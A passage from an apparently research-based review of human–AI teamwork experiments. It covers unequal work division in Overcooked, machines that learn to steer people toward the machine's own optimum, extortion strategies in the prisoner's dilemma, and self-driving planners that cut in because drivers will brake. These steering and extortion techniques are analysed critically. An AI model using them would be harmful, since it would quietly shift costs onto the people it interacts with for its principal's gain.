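Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 university students, most of whom had never played the game. Five took part in a pilot study, and the other 31 played with agents trained by four methods, including fictitious co-play and hidden-utility self-play. In Forced Coordination, teams that earned more reward also had more constructive interdependence, with a correlation of 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where one chef can do everything, the correlation was only 0.19, so a team's reward accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in how much its members cooperated.

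The people did try to cooperate. In Counter Circuit, they initiated 52 to 67 percent of the hand-offs, depending on the agent, and the agents failed to take up 70 to 98 percent of these attempts. In Forced Coordination, that failure rate was only 37 to 41 percent. When an agent leaves an onion on the counter, the person has either made the trip for nothing or has to finish it later.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the agents with a simulated person, a model trained on recorded human play. This table compares the results in Counter Circuit. COLE and MEP are other methods that train agents with varied partners.

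| Training method | Reward with simulated person | Reward with real people | Constructive interdependence with simulated person | Constructive interdependence with real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 160 | 41 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 100 | 23 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

All four agents earned less with the students than with the simulated person. The best agent in simulation came third with the students, while COLE went from joint last to first. A designer who relied on the simulated person would have picked the wrong agent for these students and overestimated how much every agent cooperated with them.

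A low count doesn't prove that anyone was treated unfairly, though. Two chefs who each make their own soups don't depend on each other, yet they may do equal work. The count can also be high when the work is divided very unequally, for example if a person fetches every onion while the agent stands by the pot.

As a remedy, Biswas and colleagues added constructive interdependence to the training reward, with a weight of 0.3. Hand-offs increased in all three methods they tested, and the reward for soups stayed about the same. These results came from training, with no human players. An agent can earn the hand-off bonus by receiving onions as well as by bringing them, so the bonus doesn't necessarily reduce the person's work.

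### Who serves the soup

Counting the jobs each partner completes shows more directly how they divide the work. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) did this in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, which introduces software for running such experiments online. In one demonstration, 23 people each played 20 rounds of *Overcooked* with a self-play agent, and 18 pairs of people played 20 rounds together.

The human pairs improved steadily. The human–AI pairs' performance didn't change significantly, but the people in them delivered a growing share of the dishes. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the people were still learning, and that this didn't show in the joint score because the agent could do most of the job by itself.

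It isn't clear that these people ended up working harder. Since a soup needs three trips with onions and one with a dish, someone who switches from onions to deliveries may walk less while appearing to contribute more. If one partner brings the onions and the other serves the soup, the first makes three trips and no deliveries, while the second makes one trip and one delivery. Researchers' choice of whether to count trips or deliveries can therefore reverse who appears to have done more.

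Pay could also have influenced the switch. Participants earned a bonus of 3 cents per dish delivered, and some may have thought that only their own deliveries counted. McDonald and Gonzalez present the experiment as a demonstration of their software rather than a definitive psychological study. It is therefore better evidence that a flat joint score can hide a change in roles than that people generally drift toward serving.

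### Waiting, adapting and checking

Besides making trips, a chef has to watch the partner, change plans and put up with delays, and a count of onions doesn't measure any of this. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

Several recent *Overcooked* experiments use the questionnaire after each game or session. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an agent that explained itself in text, in audio or not at all, and filled in the questionnaire after each of four 80-second sessions. Explanations can make an agent easier to follow, but reading or listening to them while cooking adds work. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*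 (2025) used four-minute games of 2,400 time steps, while many earlier experiments had used 400 or 600 steps. An agent has more time to adjust to the person in a longer game, though the person also has more time to get tired of an agent that doesn't adjust.

People have to do the adjusting when an agent sticks to its habits. *NestRL* (2026) compared an agent trained for mutual adaptation with PACE, an older agent given a bonus during training for identifying its type of partner. The person and the agent could prefer different recipes, but a round succeeded only if the team delivered the recipe containing the ingredient the person had picked up. The 25 participants played with both agents. They reported a lower workload and more success with the new agent, and rated it as more adaptive.

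Zhang and colleagues got similar results from 73 people who each played with six agents. Participants rated the agent trained with varied partners and kitchens as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the others. Teams with this agent also earned the most reward, so people may have rated it higher partly because they did well at the game, rather than because they had to adjust less. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to compare agents that adapt to different degrees but whose teams make the same number of soups.

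Some researchers record how long each partner stands idle. This is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because an idle partner may be resting, stuck behind the agent or left with nothing to do. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Claure and colleagues in which an algorithm decided which player got to play and which sat out. When weaker players got to play at most 25 percent of the time, they thought it was unfair that they did less work than their partners, while the stronger players thought the arrangement was fair. With a limit of 33 percent, both groups thought it was fair.

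Someone also has to check what the agent does. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* reports 1,482 sessions in which AI agents and simulated human collaborators worked on data-analysis problems. Adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating them. Performance improved when the team had a shared memory and certain actions needed a designated collaborator's approval.

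Programs played the people in those sessions, so approving an action took up nobody's time or attention. In a workplace, the employer who deploys the agent would get the better results and an employee would do the approving. Checking 30 actions a day at two minutes each would take an hour, which a score for the quality of the final answer leaves out. The sessions are good evidence that approval can improve the work, but they can't show whether the improvement is worth the burden.

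### Which partners people choose

Researchers can also ask people which teammates they prefer. An influential early experiment used *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints from each other. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an agent trained by reinforcement learning with one that followed hand-written rules. The researchers expected people to score higher with the trained agent and to like it better. Scores did not differ significantly, and people clearly preferred the rule-based agent on nearly every subjective measure.

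Later work doesn't support blaming this result on learning itself. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 241 people, in which participants preferred some learned agents to rule-based ones. The team's final score was still a weaker predictor of people's preferences than other measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) has since used *Hanabi* to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Its participants played in turn with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

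So something about the partner besides the score must matter. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) explores what that is using a game where a person and an agent catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Both players' catches count toward a team score, which both are supposed to maximize. The 287 participants compared pairs of agents, once with at most 5 targets on the field and once with at most 15. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which people chose each agent.

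| Agent | Behavior | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans its own catches without regard to the person's | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Same as Omit, and stays in the half of the field away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Same as Omit, but pauses before picking a new target | 50% | 54% |
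| Bottom-Feeder | Same as Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets first | 67% | 44% |

Teams with the Ignorant agent scored the highest when targets were scarce and close to the highest when they were plentiful, but the agent was by far the least popular. It scored the highest of the five agents and its human partners scored the lowest, partly because it caught targets they were already chasing. One participant said that a different agent "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate."

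The person gained what the agent gave up, so consideration did little harm to the team's score. Omit had the second-highest team score when targets were scarce. When they were plentiful, it scored slightly higher than the Ignorant agent, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Mayer and colleagues then tested what predicted people's choices. A gap between their score and the agent's put people off, more so when the agent was ahead, but neither score had a noticeable effect by itself. When targets were scarce, people also avoided agents that stole their targets. But equal scores weren't enough to make an agent popular. With few targets, people scored highest alongside Delay, an agent designed to narrow the gap, yet they chose it only half the time.

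The participants received a flat payment of 5 dollars, so the Ignorant agent didn't reduce their pay, but they lost a meaningful part in the game. An agent can therefore wrong a person by doing too much of the work, as well as by doing too little. In a job with piece rates, a worker left with less to do would also lose income, and the firm behind the agent would save that money.

*Equity theory*, an older account of fairness at work by the psychologist J. Stacy Adams, also treats inequity as running in both directions. As Chang and colleagues explain, a division is equitable when

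*O*₁/*I*₁ = *O*₂/*I*₂,

where *O* is what each person gets out of the work, such as pay or status, and *I* is what they put in, such as effort or experience. Someone who puts in 10 and gets 5 is in an inequitable position next to a colleague who puts in 5 and gets 5, but so is the colleague. In *Overcooked*, the outcomes are equal by design, so any difference in effort makes the ratios unequal. The theory doesn't say how to weigh a trip with an onion against a minute of standing idle, and if being useful is part of what people get out of the work, the idle chef is getting less than the reward suggests.

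### When people want separate jobs

One objection is that dividing labor unequally is often efficient, and people often like it. Having one person cook and another serve doesn't wrong either of them, and a team that split every task equally would probably make less soup. If so, low interdependence and an uneven count of deliveries are not reasons for concern.

Good evidence supports part of this. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), McDonald and Gonzalez trained an *Overcooked* agent with settings that a person could adjust to encourage or discourage putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. The 116 participants, who earned a bonus for each dish, played with three versions of the agent. They could adjust the settings of the first and see but not change those of the second, while those of the third were hidden.

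In three of the five kitchens, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings would have earned at least as many dishes. They wanted a clear division of labor, and some accepted a lower expected score to get it. The popularity of the Divide agent in the target game suggests the same preference, at least when each half of the field had plenty of targets.

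But participants also cared about who divided the work. When McDonald and Gonzalez held the score constant, people rated the adjustable agent 0.83 points more enjoyable on a 21-step scale than the one with fixed, visible settings. An extra dish raised the rating by 0.63 points, so being able to assign the jobs raised it about as much as 1.3 extra dishes per round. The two versions were equally predictable, so predictability can't explain the difference.

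Chang and colleagues tested a case in which the agent assigns the work. A simulated robot in a virtual bakery told two workers which cookies to decorate. The first version of their "fair" algorithm was meant to balance the workers' abilities and preferences, and a simulation predicted that people would give it the top rating of 7 for fairness. The six participants gave it 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for an algorithm that only maximized output. Participants who were best at a task wanted to do more of it, but the algorithm held them back to equalize contributions.

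A revised algorithm weighted efficiency at 70 percent and equity at 30 percent. Seven people tried it, all of whom were better than their teammate at the easier cookies but preferred the harder ones. The efficient algorithm gave them the easier cookies in all 8 rounds, while the revised one gave them the harder cookies in 3.6 rounds on average. Output fell from 16.3 cookies to 14.5. The participants thought the revised algorithm took better account of preferences, but they rated the two almost the same for overall fairness, at 5.00 and 4.86. Chang and colleagues asked four of the participants which robot they would pick for the next job, and they split evenly between the two.

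These results are hints at most, with six and seven participants and no statistical tests. They suggest that people will put up with work they don't enjoy if it makes the team more productive, which supports the objection. However, the efficient algorithm never gave the less capable teammate the work it was best at, and that teammate was a program that the participants believed to be a person, so nobody who lost out under the efficient division rated it. In the experiment by Claure and colleagues, where the stronger and weaker players were all people, the stronger ones approved of a division that the weaker ones thought was unfair.

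An unequal division of work is easier to justify on grounds of efficiency when the person with the worse job has agreed to it or can change it. One way to arrange this is to let people set an agent's role, but the agent has to keep to that role. McDonald and Gonzalez found that participants enjoyed working with an agent less when they thought it had departed from its settings, especially if they had chosen those settings themselves.

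## Predicting people and steering them

People who work with an agent adjust to how it behaves, so an agent that can predict their adjustments can steer them by choosing its own behavior. A kitchen robot does this when it waits by the pot until the cook fetches the onion herself, which saves the kitchen's owner some wear on the machine. The cook fetches the onion because that is her best response to the robot's behavior, even though nobody has given her an order or lied to her.

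Let *h* be the person's action and *m* the agent's. The person's cost, *C*₁(*h*, *m*), and the agent's cost, *C*₂(*h*, *m*), both depend on both actions, and each side tries to keep its own cost low. A policy *m* = π(*h*) sets the agent's action for each action the person might take. The person's best response to the policy is the *h* that minimizes *C*₁(*h*, π(*h*)). An agent with a good human model can predict this response for every policy it might adopt, then adopt the policy whose predicted response gives the lowest *C*₂.

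How much the agent gains depends on what it commits to. In simultaneous play, each side keeps responding to the other's latest action until they reach a Nash equilibrium. A leader predicts how the follower will respond, then picks one action and holds it, as when the robot parks by the pot. If the prediction is right, the agent does at least as well by leading as it would at the Nash equilibrium, because it could always lead with its Nash action.

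An agent has more control when it commits to a policy, because the policy also determines what would happen if the person acted differently. A robot that brings one onion for every two the cook brings gives her a reason not to slack, because it would bring fewer onions if she did. Game theorists call the outcome of the agent's best policy a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*.

### Three experiments with a moving bar

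Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested these ideas on people they recruited online. *Scientific Reports* published the work in August 2025. Each participant moved a cursor from side to side, which set *h* between −1 and 1, and watched a bar on the screen. The height of the bar showed the participant's own cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. The machine's action and the machine's cost stayed hidden. The two cost functions were

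*C*₁ = *h*²/2 + 7*m*²/30 − *hm*/3 + 2*h*/15 − 22*m*/75 + 12/125

*C*₂ = *m*²/2 + *h*² − *hm*.

The person's cost is zero at *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, while the machine's is zero when both actions are 0. Their interests therefore partly conflict. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants, who received a flat 2 dollars for 10 to 14 minutes. Nobody collected the machine's savings in these experiments, but in a product they would go to the firm that deployed it.

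In the first experiment, the machine changed its action in whichever direction lowered its own cost, a method called gradient descent. Sixty times a second, it applied the rule

new *m* = *m* − α(*m* − *h*),

where α sets the speed. At α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, its Nash action, and at α = 1 it copied the person's action at once. Everyone played at each of seven speeds twice, for 40 seconds at a time.

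People settled near −0.2 with the motionless machine, as the Nash equilibrium predicts, and near 0.2 with the fastest machine. When the machine copies a person immediately, she is in effect choosing both actions, so the bar shows her *C*₁(*h*, *h*), which is lowest at 0.2. This makes her the leader, although she doesn't know that the machine is following her. The machine's quick reactions lowered her predicted cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and left its own at 0.020.

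*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a similar game: as the AI adapted faster, people's costs fell while the AI's stayed about constant. When a grid of shaded dots showed people their costs at nearby cursor positions, outcomes moved back toward the Nash equilibrium, where the person does worse than as leader. A likely reason is that the dots showed costs for the machine's current action and left out how the machine would respond once the cursor moved.

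In the second experiment, the machine built a simple human model. It played *m* = *Lh* for one 20-second trial, then the same rule plus a small constant for another. Dividing the change in the person's action by the change in its own gave *B*, an estimate of how strongly she reacted to the machine. The machine then switched to the best response to someone who reacts that way:

new *L* = (1 − 2*B*) / (1 − *B*).

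The machine did this ten times, starting from *L* = 1, where it copied her. The model was accurate, but using it made the machine worse off. When the machine copies people, the theory predicts *B* = −0.2, meaning that they move down a little when the machine moves up. The formula then gives *L* = 1.17, so the machine amplifies the person's movements. She wants the machine to be at 0.7, and amplification makes it easier for her to pull it there.

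Repeating the update leads to *L* ≈ 1.35, where the person's predicted cost is 0.060 and the machine's has more than doubled, to 0.043. In the experiment, people's actions moved part of the way there, and their costs fell while the machine's rose. The learning rule is flawed because it treats the person's way of reacting as fixed, when she changes it every time the machine changes its policy.

The third experiment dropped the estimate of how people react and measured results. The machine played *m* = *Lh* in one trial and *m* = (*L* + Δ)*h* in the next, with Δ a small change in slope. It compared its own costs and moved *L* in the cheaper direction:

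new *L* = *L* − 2 × (cost with *L* + Δ − cost with *L*) / Δ.

The machine again started by copying the person. Over ten pairs of trials, which took less than seven minutes, *L* fell toward 5/11 and both actions moved toward 0, the machine's ideal. By the end, the machine's cost was not significantly different from zero.

The value 5/11 works because it cancels what the person would gain by moving away from 0. If the machine stayed at 0, she could shorten the bar by moving left to about −0.13, which would raise the machine's cost. Under *m* = 5*h*/11, the machine follows her. For each 0.01 she moves left from 0, her own movement lowers her cost by about 0.0013, and the machine's movement raises it by the same amount. Moving in either direction doesn't shorten the bar, so she stays at 0. The machine also stays at 0, and an observer would see two motionless players and no sign of pressure.

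The result didn't depend on where the machine started. In a further test with 18 people, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine nine different ideal points, and the same method moved people toward each of them. The machine only had to try policies on people and record its own costs, without any information about what they wanted. A firm with many customers could do the same with its sales figures.

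Designers can also try out policies in simulation. *Deep mechanism design* describes training in two nested loops, in which simulated players adapt quickly to a fixed policy while a planner slowly improves the policy. In one study it cites, the planner learned to lead the simulated players to stable outcomes that its designers wanted. Traffic planners that anticipate how drivers will respond work on the same principle.

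People don't seem to predict and steer each other much, at least in simple movement tasks. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people played games such as a physical version of the prisoner's dilemma, and most pairs ended up at Nash equilibria. People who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

A person could in principle study the machine's learning rule and steer it in turn, but Chasnov and colleagues didn't observe this. They found that people responded almost optimally to every policy, which makes steering possible. Such responses may be harder to rely on outside a task with one cursor and one bar. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* reports that people's ability to respond optimally, and to reason about what others will do, depends heavily on how complex the game is.

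### Adding up the costs

Putting the predicted actions into the two cost functions gives the split at each outcome. Chasnov and colleagues didn't combine the two players' costs into a joint score, so the totals are not theirs.

| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play (Nash) | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.164 |
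| Machine leads with a fixed action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.124 |
| Person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| End point of the second experiment | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.103 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Person's optimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

In the third experiment, the machine moved people away from the outcome where they lead and to the machine's own optimum. The total cost falls from 0.100 to 0.096, so a designer who looked only at the joint score would record a 4 percent improvement, but the person's cost rises by a fifth. Because the display showed the square root of the cost, her bar gets only about 10 percent taller.

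The improvement in the total also depends on how each cost function is scaled, which Chasnov and colleagues chose arbitrarily. If the person's cost counted twice, the total cost would rise from 0.180 to 0.192 instead of falling. If her cost had a weight of 1.25, the total would be the same in both outcomes.

Checking outcomes for efficiency wouldn't protect the person either. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no one can do better without someone else doing worse. The machine's optimum is the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium among those that Chasnov and colleagues aimed for. At the outcome where the person leads, both sides could still do better, so someone who judged outcomes by efficiency alone would approve of the steering.

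But the machine's principal could have gained without making the person worse off. At *h* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.07, which Chasnov and colleagues did not test, the person's cost is 0.079, slightly less than when she leads, and the machine's is about 0.001. By the same theory, a policy with a slope of about 0.49 would keep her there. The machine's cost would still fall by more than nine-tenths. Her loss in the third experiment comes from the target the designers gave the machine, and a slightly different target would have avoided it.

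Leading with a fixed action helps both sides compared with simultaneous play. The person's cost falls from 0.144 to 0.108 and the machine's from 0.020 to 0.016. The person's cost at the machine's optimum is also a third lower than in simultaneous play, so whether the third experiment leaves the person better or worse off depends on the baseline.

None of these figures measures burden. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, but Chasnov and colleagues published the answers for all the experiments together, so we can't tell whether people found it more tiring or frustrating to play with a machine that was steering them.

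### Steering toward what the person wants

The same research group has used similar methods to find the person's optimum. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) have in mind devices such as exoskeletons, where the machine's principal is its wearer. The wearer's optimum minimizes some quantity the machine can't observe, such as the energy used in walking. In their experiments, this quantity was (*h*² + *m*²)/2, which is lowest when both actions are 0. Only the person saw it, as the size of a circle on a screen.

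The machine learns from where people try to take it. Suppose it starts at *m* = 0.4. In one trial it stays there and records that the person settles at 0. In another it moves along with her, so that *m* = *h* + 0.4. Because she wants the machine closer to 0, she moves to −0.2 and brings it to 0.2. The machine takes 0.2 as its new estimate of where she wants it and starts again. In theory, the remaining error halves each time.

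Eighty people played this version from eight starting points, and 60 more played versions in which one or both sides controlled two dimensions. The machine's estimates consistently approached the true optimum within ten rounds of trials. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) later proved that a helper of this kind, which sees only actions, reaches the best policies if the hidden cost function meets certain conditions on its shape. They tested the helper with people and with an AI agent balancing a pole on a cart.

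In these games the machine has no interests of its own, so there are no gains to split between it and the person. There would be with the cost functions from Chasnov and colleagues, and Isa and colleagues mention pilot experiments in which their 2025 algorithm also worked for those functions. The machine's cost at the person's optimum there is 0.185, which makes the combined cost the highest in the table. A machine that served the person perfectly would therefore rank last on a joint score.

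The main weakness of the 2025 experiments is that the researchers told people what to minimize. Nobody knows yet whether the method works when people have their own goals, which may be vague or change from day to day. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that sees what a person does in each round but not the preference behind it. The assistant learns what reward their combined actions earned, but can't work out what a different action would have earned. The paper proves that in some settings this puts fundamental limits on learning to help optimally.

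Other researchers have the machine estimate the person's cost function directly. The robot in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* does this while a person tracks a target. When ten participants switched from passive to active, the robot's estimate of how much they cared about their position rose and leveled off within about 15 seconds. It dropped quickly when they became passive again. A robot that can detect effort this fast could step in when someone tires, but it could also use the same estimate to find out how little help a person will put up with.

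### Extortion and how people punish it

Steering works as long as people choose the response that is best for them, and in repeated games they sometimes refuse to. The main evidence comes from *extortion strategies*, which Press and Dyson discovered in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortioner cooperates often enough that the other player does best by always cooperating, but defects often enough to score higher than that player.

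In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyzes the data, each player earned 30 cents in a round if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 cents and the other got nothing. The students could see the other player's moves but didn't know it was a program.

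The strongest extortioner opened by defecting and never cooperated right after the student had defected. After a round in which both had cooperated, it cooperated with a probability of 69 percent. After a round in which it had defected against a cooperating student, the probability was 54 percent. Over many rounds, these numbers force the relation

student's pay − 10 = (program's pay − 10) / 3,

with both in cents per round. Of everything the two gain over mutual defection, the program gets three-quarters, whatever the student does. The student controls only the size of the gain. By always cooperating, she would earn about 19 cents a round and the program about 37.

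An agent that assumed people would maximize their own pay would therefore expect 37 cents a round. The program actually got 19.2 cents, and the students got about 13. Compared with full cooperation, the students gave up about 6 cents a round and the program lost about 18. Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with the two extortionate programs and 68 percent with two generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated.

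Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment. More than half of the participants said afterward that equality had affected their decisions. Cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the strong extortioner 2.9 cents. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. A principal choosing among these four programs to play against these students would have earned more with a generous one.

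These students resisted, while the people watching the bar did not. One likely reason is that the students knew what the other player had done in each round and could work out how much it was earning. People with the bar saw only their own cost, so they had nothing to compare it with and no opponent to punish. If so, showing people what the agent's principal gains would give them some protection, and an agent that hides this would be more profitable to use.

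Punishment isn't a dependable defense, though. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reported the opposite result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes experiments between people in which extortionate players earned less than generous ones until the researchers added a 10-euro bonus. Partners punished the extortionate players by defecting, but those players didn't become more cooperative.

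Power also helps one side take more of the gains. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game in which the stronger player's partner could lose their place to someone else. Of the 29 stronger players, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't extort, while their partners earned 16.1 instead of 22.1. Combined pay was nearly the same (43.2 cents with extortion and 44.2 without), so a joint score would show almost none of this difference. A platform that can easily replace a worker or a customer is in a similar position to the stronger players.

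*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, so that giving in is a stable response. In other games, the attempt ends cooperation.

Principals may want agents that extort for them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups elected representatives to decide how much each group would contribute toward a common target. Voters favored representatives who got the other groups to make up for what their own group held back. A firm faces the same temptation when it chooses a negotiating agent.

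### When people get the better of the machine

A program can also earn less than the people it plays against. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, the strongly generous program always cooperated after the student had cooperated, and sometimes after the student had defected. The students earned about 28 cents a round with it, while the program earned 23.7. They got ahead by defecting now and then. When a student defected while the program cooperated, the program still had an 18 percent chance of cooperating in the next round.

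The students would have earned more by always cooperating. Two players who always cooperate get 30 cents each, so the students' defections cost them about 2 cents a round and the program about 6. Many apparently worked this out, since more than 63 percent of those facing the two generous programs cooperated in all of the last ten rounds. Nobody told the students they were playing against a program, so the result can't show whether people treat machines worse than each other.

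People can also exploit a predictable machine in games of pure conflict. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reviews an experiment by Brockbank and colleagues in which people played against programs whose moves followed a regular pattern. People could exploit some patterns, but they typically needed tens of rounds to gain an advantage. Someone who meets an agent once, to book a room or dispute a bill, has no time to learn its patterns.

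An older experiment shows that predicting people's moves and choosing the best reply can be a poor strategy. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) had 58 people play four games, for 50 rounds or slightly more, against each other and against two learning algorithms. One algorithm estimated how its partner would act after each combination of moves and computed the best reply. It earned less against people than people earned against each other. Like the machine in the second bar experiment, it had a model of human behavior but used it only to respond to people.

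The other algorithm, S++, chose between leader and follower strategies during play and did about as well against people as other people did. In Chicken, a game where each player wants the other to give way, it spent the first rounds trying to bully its partner. When two copies of S++ met, neither could bully the other, and they learned to compromise. This gave both a good payoff but sometimes took more than 50 rounds. Current AI agents are far more capable than either algorithm, but the difference between following and leading doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions are.

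### Giving up money because of a prediction

People can lose out to a predictor even if it can't predict anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, based on a thought experiment called Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

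In the first study, 41 percent of people gave up the dollar when the instructions said that an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had decided. In the second study, the figures were 45 percent with an AI, 42 percent when people had first chatted with it, and 15 percent with a random generator. Across the two studies combined, the AI framing multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. None of the studies used a real prediction. In the first, the "AI" always predicted that people would take one box.

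Naito and Shirado put the loss at 10.7 to 42.9 percent of earnings, depending on the baseline. If about 43 percent of people each give up a dollar, the average loss is 43 cents, which is 10.7 percent of the 4 dollars available when the second box is full and 42.9 percent of the 1 dollar available when it's empty. These figures overstate the effect of the AI framing, because some people also left the dollar behind without it. Compared with the random generator in the second study, the framing cost people about 28 cents on average.

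Taking one box may be reasonable for someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice, since they may treat that choice as evidence of what's in the box. If the AI is right with probability *q*, this reasoning gives one box an expected value of 3*q* dollars and both boxes 1 + 3(1 − *q*), so one box is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. In the second study, people thought on average that the AI would be right about 62 percent of the time, which makes both boxes the better choice even by this reasoning. People who took one box also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both, so belief in its accuracy can't fully explain their choice.

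The effect weakened with experience but didn't disappear. In the fourth study, participants made the choice five times and saw the prediction after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share of this group who took only one box fell, but it was still 31 percent in the last round, about twice the rate with the random generator. As people changed their behavior, the accuracy of the predictions across both groups rose from 51 to 59 percent, even though the program gave each participant the same prediction every round.

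In the studies with boxes, the researchers kept the money that people left behind. The third study included a more realistic case, in which a job applicant is waiting to hear from a company whose AI has predicted whether she will interview elsewhere. The company makes offers only to applicants it expects not to interview elsewhere, and its decision is already final. Turning down another interview can't help her, but it helps the company by reducing competition for her. Across this and two similar scenarios, people chose the equivalent of one box 27 percent of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 37 percent when a human expert had, and 11 percent when nobody had.

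## Cars and people deciding who yields

When two road users need the same stretch of road, one saves a few seconds because the other waits. An automated car that predicts how people will respond can often go first. Its passenger then arrives sooner, and if the car is a robotaxi, its operator can fit in more rides.

### Cutting in because the driver will brake

Suppose an automated car has to move into the next lane, where a human driver is coming up from behind. If the car slows down and merges behind her, its passenger loses 4 seconds. If it merges in front of her, the passenger loses no time, but she has to brake and loses 3 seconds.

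A traditional planner predicts the driver's path and then keeps out of it. It assumes that she will hold her speed, so merging in front would mean a crash, and the car merges behind her. An *interaction-aware* planner handles the merge in a different order:

1. It takes one possible path for the car.
2. It predicts how the driver would respond to that path.
3. It scores the outcome by the car's own reward, which covers things such as safety and progress.
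4. It repeats this for other paths, picks the one with the highest score, and starts again a fraction of a second later.

Step 2 predicts that the driver will brake if the car cuts in. The planner therefore finds that cutting in causes no crash and no delay for the passenger, so the car cuts in. The total delay falls from 4 seconds to 3, which improves a joint score such as average travel time, but the driver now bears all of the delay.

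The approach goes back to *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016). Let *m* be the car's path over the next moments and *h* the driver's. The planner picks the *m* that maximizes

*R*₂(*x*, *m*, *b*(*x*, *m*)),

where *x* stands for the current positions and speeds, *R*₂ is the car's reward, and *b*(*x*, *m*) is the driver's best response, given her own reward *R*₁(*x*, *m*, *h*). The driver's reward appears only inside the prediction. The planner uses it to work out what she will do and gives it no weight in choosing the path.

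Sadigh and colleagues estimated *R*₁ using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain how people drive. They assumed that drivers are roughly but not perfectly optimal, with the probability of a path proportional to exp(*R*₁).

The resulting car merged in front of a driver to slow her down and blocked two lanes to move her into a third. At a four-way stop it backed up slightly, which got the other driver to go first. No one had programmed these maneuvers as signals. In a laboratory study, people drove the other car, and the results suggested that the planner could change their behavior as intended. The study leaves open what those drivers lost as a result.

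Influencing other drivers isn't always bad for them. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* says that research on such influence aims for safer outcomes, and notes that a car changing lanes nudges its way in and makes others slow down. But researchers rarely check how the other driver fares. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports that most work on new controllers evaluates them only on performance, such as avoiding collisions or keeping to the lane efficiently.

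### Drivers who don't follow

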